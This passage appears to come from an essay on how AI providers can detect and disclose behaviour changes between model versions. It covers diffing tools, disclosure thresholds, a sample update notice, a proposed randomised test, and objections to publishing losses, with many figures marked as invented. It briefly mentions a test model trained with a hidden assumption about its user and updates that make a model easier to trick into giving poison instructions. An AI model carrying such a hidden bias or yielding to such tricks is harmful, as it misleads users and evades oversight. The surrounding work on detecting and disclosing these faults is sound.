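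Neither method discovered that one test model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers to these requests. Rare behaviour is difficult to find in any sample. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of not containing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Kempf and colleagues also warn that the judge can be wrong and that everyday requests may not reveal changes in specialised work.

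A table can contain wrong figures. Diffing mostly finds changes in behaviour, while other tools look for lost performance. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, compared versions of programs that sort texts into categories. Their tool alters test sentences in ways that should affect the answer predictably, then checks whether each version responds as expected. Over three updates it found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release, even though common updates could leave overall performance intact.

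*BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a tool that compares how much probability two models give to each word of the same text. The tool groups words that appear in similar contexts and labels the groups where one model does better. A developer could run such a tool on its own models more easily than an outsider, who often can't see those probabilities.

These tools could suggest new rows for the card, but the provider should confirm each suggestion with a separate count before publishing it.

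### When to interrupt

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that telling users about every change would overload them and telling them nothing would leave their habits out of date. They propose a threshold. The provider measures several qualities of the system, such as its accuracy for different groups, and adds up how far each has moved:

Δ = Σᵢ |mᵢ(now) − mᵢ(at launch)|

Here mᵢ is the score for quality i. The provider discloses the update if Δ exceeds ε, a limit it sets for each product. Gains can't cancel losses, because Δ counts the size of each change, whatever its sign. In the invented card, the score for facts changed by 0.07, instructions by 0.05 and formulas by 0, so Δ is 0.12, although the average changed by less than 0.01.

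The rule has two weaknesses as a trigger for notices. It always compares each update with the version at launch, so once Δ has passed the limit, the next update triggers another notice even if that update changes nothing. It can also miss losses within a group. If an update breaks 80 instructions and repairs 80 others, accuracy stays the same and Δ is zero.

A simpler rule would be to interrupt users when a task group has lost more than 5% of its right answers since the last version they were told about. In the draft, the losses were 8.9% for instructions, 2.6% for facts and 1.1% for formulas (all invented figures), so only instructions would justify an interruption. The 5% limit is a judgement, and a provider should set it much lower for questions about medicine doses.

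Smaller changes would still be recorded. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for regulators. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require new safety tests. A measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt or the routing, would require a log entry within a fixed time. Most users would not need to read that log.

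### The notice in ChatGPT

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their proposal with an invented AI tool that helps hospital doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After an update that slightly improves the tool overall, doctors would see a banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75 "may differ from previous behaviour". They could tap it to see which recommendations had changed and in which direction. Hospital managers would get a fuller summary, and auditors would get the complete record.

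Separate layers for different readers are a good idea, but the banner leaves out the direction of the change. A doctor who doesn't tap it won't know whether to expect too many transfers or too few. Readers can miss a detail outside the main instructions, as doctors may have done with the pioglitazone warnings. The main text of a notice should therefore include the direction of the change and what to do about it:

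> GPT-5.2 Instant changed on 10 February. Its step-by-step instructions now leave out a step more often. About 15 in 100 contain a mistake, up from 10 (both figures invented). Your past experience with its instructions may no longer apply. Before you start a repair, check the manufacturer's guide. See an example.

The notice omits the new tone because users can see it for themselves. It also omits the improved accuracy on work, rent and tax, because interruptions stay meaningful if they come only when something has got worse. ChatGPT could report that improvement in a small line under the next answer on those subjects, such as "Answers like this are now right 85 times in 100, up from 78" (both figures are invented).

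The example would show the old and new answers to "How do I replace a bathroom tap?" In this invented pair, the old answer starts with turning off the water, while the new one starts with unscrewing the tap and never mentions the water. The provider should illustrate the most common new mistake, using a question that the old version nearly always got right and the new one nearly always gets wrong. It should print the error rate beside the pair so that readers don't assume the mistake is typical.

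| Feature of the notice | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt only for losses | Analogy | People stop reading security warnings that resemble everyday messages |
| Tell established users of the task first | Direct | In the game with Marvin, people who had learned the old errors did worse when the errors moved |
| Appear when the person next asks for instructions | Judgement | The warning arrives when she can use it |
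| A short pause and a design used for nothing else | Analogy | Dialog boxes that made people wait or act got more of them to respond |
| State the error rate | Direct | Students who read "20% wrong" before a task stayed cautious, though the AI had not been updated |
| Name a safer alternative | Analogy | Some doctors moved patients to a similar drug that later needed restrictions |
| Show old and new answers side by side | Direct | This helped people reject bad updates to a game-playing agent |
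| Print the error rate beside the example | Judgement | One striking failure can't show how common failures are |
| Stop after three showings | Judgement | Further repetition would mostly annoy people |
| Tell the same people when the fault is fixed | Analogy | Veterans' use of varenicline recovered slowly after its warning ended |

The provider could find established users by looking for people who had asked for instructions at least five times in the past three months. This would mean sorting old conversations by topic, which some users would reasonably dislike. The provider could instead show the notice to anyone who asks for instructions after the update. Some newcomers with no habits to change would see it too, but the provider would not need to search anyone's history.

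The provider should also stop showing the notice if a later update makes it untrue. A user who still sees the warning after the provider has fixed the instructions would be checking them needlessly.

### A randomised test

A provider can find out whether the notice works by giving everyone the same new model and varying only what they read about it. Participants would first spend two weeks with the old version, answering questions in all three task groups and seeing which answers were right, so that they had habits to unlearn. The provider would then switch all of them to the new version and assign them at random to one of four groups:

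| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing |
| General notice | "GPT-5.2 Instant has been updated. It can make mistakes." |
| Specific notice | The warning about instructions and the line about facts |
| Specific notice with demonstration | The same text, with the two answers about the tap |

The general notice should have the same size, colour and pause as the specific one. Otherwise a difference between the two groups could come from the design instead of the words.

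Each person would then see 20 answers per task group, recorded in advance so that everybody judges the same ones. For each answer, they could use it as it stands or spend time checking it. Checking a right answer would count as under-reliance, even if the person then used it. A successful notice would produce a different change in each task group, compared with no notice:

| Task group | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
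|---|---|---|
| Instructions (worse) | Falls | Rises little |
| Facts (better) | Rises little | Falls |
| Formulas (unchanged) | No change | No change |

If people check everything more often after reading the notice, over-reliance on instructions will fall and the notice will seem to work. The formulas would reveal the problem, because people would also check those more often for no reason.

Even a well-targeted notice will cause some unnecessary checks. Suppose one cuts over-reliance (using wrong instructions) from 80% to 50% and raises under-reliance (checking right ones) from 5% to 20%. Out of 100 instructions, 15 of which are wrong, people would use 4.5 fewer wrong ones and check about 13 more right ones. That is almost three unnecessary checks for each mistake avoided, which is worthwhile for plumbing, where a mistake can do serious damage, but not for folding napkins.

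Participants should also estimate how many of the next 100 instructions will contain a mistake. The true figure in this example is 15, so if people who saw the demonstration guess 40, the demonstration has made them too wary. Hiding the error rate from half of that group would show whether printing it prevents the overestimate.

Such a test needs many people because a good model makes few mistakes. Each participant sees 20 instructions, and only three are wrong. The provider would need about 385 wrong ones in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%. Because one person's decisions tend to be similar, that would take roughly 205 people per group, or 820 in all, if the correlation between a person's decisions is 0.3. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, and 20 of them used laypeople or paid online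 workers instead of people who did the task regularly.

The provider should repeat the measurements with new questions after four weeks of ordinary use. If a quarter of the participants drop out by then, the provider would need to start with about 1,100. It could also send half of those who remain two notices about trivial changes during the four weeks, to test whether such notices weaken the response to the next important one.

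Withholding a warning from some users is hard to justify if a mistake could injure them. The provider could run the test before releasing the update, use harmless tasks, and tell everyone about the fault at the end.

### Clicks and satisfaction

Counting clicks is easier than running this test, but a click on "Got it" may only mean that the user wanted to close the box. Comparing people who opened the example with people who didn't would also mislead, since careful people are more likely to open it and would have checked their answers anyway. Ferrario and Hatherley want users to acknowledge notices so that a hospital can later establish who knew about a change. Acknowledgements would show who received the notice, but not who understood it. They could also let a provider blame a user who clicked without reading.

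Satisfaction ratings can be misleading. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people's ratings did not show which demonstration had helped them. A notice that contains only good news will probably please people more than one about missing steps. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

Overall agreement with the assistant is no better. The office worker's did not change after the update, although she was accepting more wrong answers.

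### Objections to publishing losses

A provider can announce a problem before it knows what has changed, and add what it learns to the same notice later. Providers often don't know what has changed, as when OpenAI accidentally cut ChatGPT's thinking time. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) told developers that the company was investigating a potential issue and checking how it affected users. The first message did not describe the fault, so developers could do little except test their own software.

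Automated comparison would also catch some accidental changes, particularly in length. In one of Kempf and colleagues' tests, the first method detected that a retrained model gave much shorter answers. A count confirmed that the average had fallen from 495.8 tokens to 68.1 (a token is a word or part of one).

Companies have reasons to announce only improvements. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers keep a changelog, but only three or four of them (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in existing models' behavior. Only two flag changes that affect safety.

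The best evidence that bad news gets left out comes from another kind of document, the policies in which AI developers commit to testing models for dangerous abilities. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of each policy with the developer's own account of what had changed. The accounts failed to individually identify 64% of the 392 significant changes, though they mentioned the general area for about half of those they missed.

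Developers left out 70% of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, and 52% of those that strengthened one. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for how much an AI speeds up research, but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

Zhu does not conclude that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write such accounts may just be keen on what they have added. AI models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. The finding also concerns promises, not answers from a chatbot. Still, the finding supports a fixed format with a required column for losses. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave out fewer changes, and length mattered less, but eight pairs of documents are too few to be sure.

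A company could satisfy this format and still choose tasks that make the update look good, so it should publish its list of task groups before testing and keep the same groups for each version. The individual questions should change, because the company might otherwise train the model on them. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders test the model with questions the company hasn't seen.

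The objection about misuse is strong for some losses. If an update makes a model easier to trick into explaining how to make a poison, a card that describes the trick would help people use it. The provider should fix the fault first and give the details only to auditors, but it could still publish an overall rate. Six of the nine providers already publish safety comparisons between versions, and Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how refusal rates changed from Gemini 3 Pro. The objection doesn't apply to ordinary losses, such as a missing step in plumbing instructions, so it can't justify leaving those out.

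A notice may also cause needless distrust. People carry some of their opinion of an assistant from one task to another, so a warning about instructions could make them doubt its spreadsheet formulas. The test would measure this. The provider could then add "Spreadsheet formulas have not changed" and test again.

The commercial version of this worry is harder to answer. A company that publishes its model's losses may look worse than a competitor that has the same losses but publishes no card. Few companies will want to go first unless a law requires all of them to publish or someone else publishes the figures for every provider.

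### Who else could publish the differences

Academic researchers already publish such comparisons, but usually only once, for the models that interest them. A permanent monitor would be more useful. Zhu describes one that tracks company policies. The AI Policy Watchtower, run by the nonprofit The Midas Project, logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The EU's AI Office is another candidate. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the office each update to their safety framework within five business days and explain how and why it changed. The office could ask for a table of gained and lost tasks in the same way, though the duty Zhu describes does not cover this.

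Outside testers face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through broad bans on competing uses. Cohere, which came second for transparency in their scorecard, forbids benchmarking outright. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a ban on competing uses, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testers who work in the public interest, publish their methods and notify the provider.

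Outsiders also have trouble finding out which model they are testing. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which dated version of a model its chatbot is using. A monitor that wants to help ordinary users would have to put its questions to the chatbot itself, as Vasilyev did. It would also have to collect the old version's answers before an update, even though it may not know that an update is coming.

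Asking each of the 3,000 questions in the invented card five times a week would take 15,000 answers a week, or 780,000 a year, for every model. A monitor with less money could ask 200 questions about instructions five times a week. If the loss were as large as the invented one, the new version would get about 16 of the 180 questions that the old version got right wrong, enough for the monitor to notice. With a loss of 1%, it would get about two of them wrong, too few to distinguish from chance.
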